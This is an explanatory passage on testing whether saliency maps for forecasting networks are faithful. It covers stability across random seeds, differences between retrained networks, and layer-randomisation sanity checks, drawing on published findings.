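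Before attributing variation in explanations to the forecaster, it helps to explain one trained network several times with different random samples, because any variation between those runs comes from the explanation method. For example, Kechyn's five random seeds changed only the sample of background data, and the lead in the deletion test stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. The test result is therefore stable for that network, but these runs don't establish whether a retrained network would rely on the same inputs.

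If the explanations are stable for each network but differ between networks, the networks probably use different inputs. The explanation of the deployed network can still be right, but it doesn't support a general statement such as "load here depends on dew point". When the variables that swap ranks are close substitutes, such as dew point and air pressure in the Beijing data, the team can report one joint score for the group. Löffler and colleagues also found that training settings meant to prevent overfitting affected the maps' faithfulness scores, so those settings should be the same for all the networks being compared.

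### Randomise the weights

The last check asks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it with a linear function, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new map. For a deep network, the test runs as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
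3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Another version randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. A map fails if it changes little while the network's output turns into noise, because it then reflects the input or the network's design rather than what the network learned. A simple way to compare a forecaster's maps is the rank correlation between their cells' scores.

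Löffler and colleagues ran the randomisation check on time-series classifiers. The maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one example) changed after randomisation, as they should. Layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM often gave similar maps before and after. These three methods pass scores back through the network under special rules, and Löffler and colleagues explain that such methods can highlight features that even a random network would extract.

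This check is particularly useful for maps that favour recent hours. If the method includes a decay with age, as *NVExplain*'s does, the decay remains whatever the model's weights are. Vanishing gradients can also make a recurrent network's gradient maps favour recent hours before any training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this check depends on the data. If each image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both give maps that highlight it. The researchers built images with two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. On this task, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the check.

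To apply the same idea to forecasting, we can train two networks on identical inputs, one to predict a target that follows the temperature and the other a target that follows the holiday flag. If their maps look alike, the method isn't showing which variable each network uses. Unlike the version with random weights, this test compares two working networks, so a difference between their maps is more likely to reflect what each one learned.
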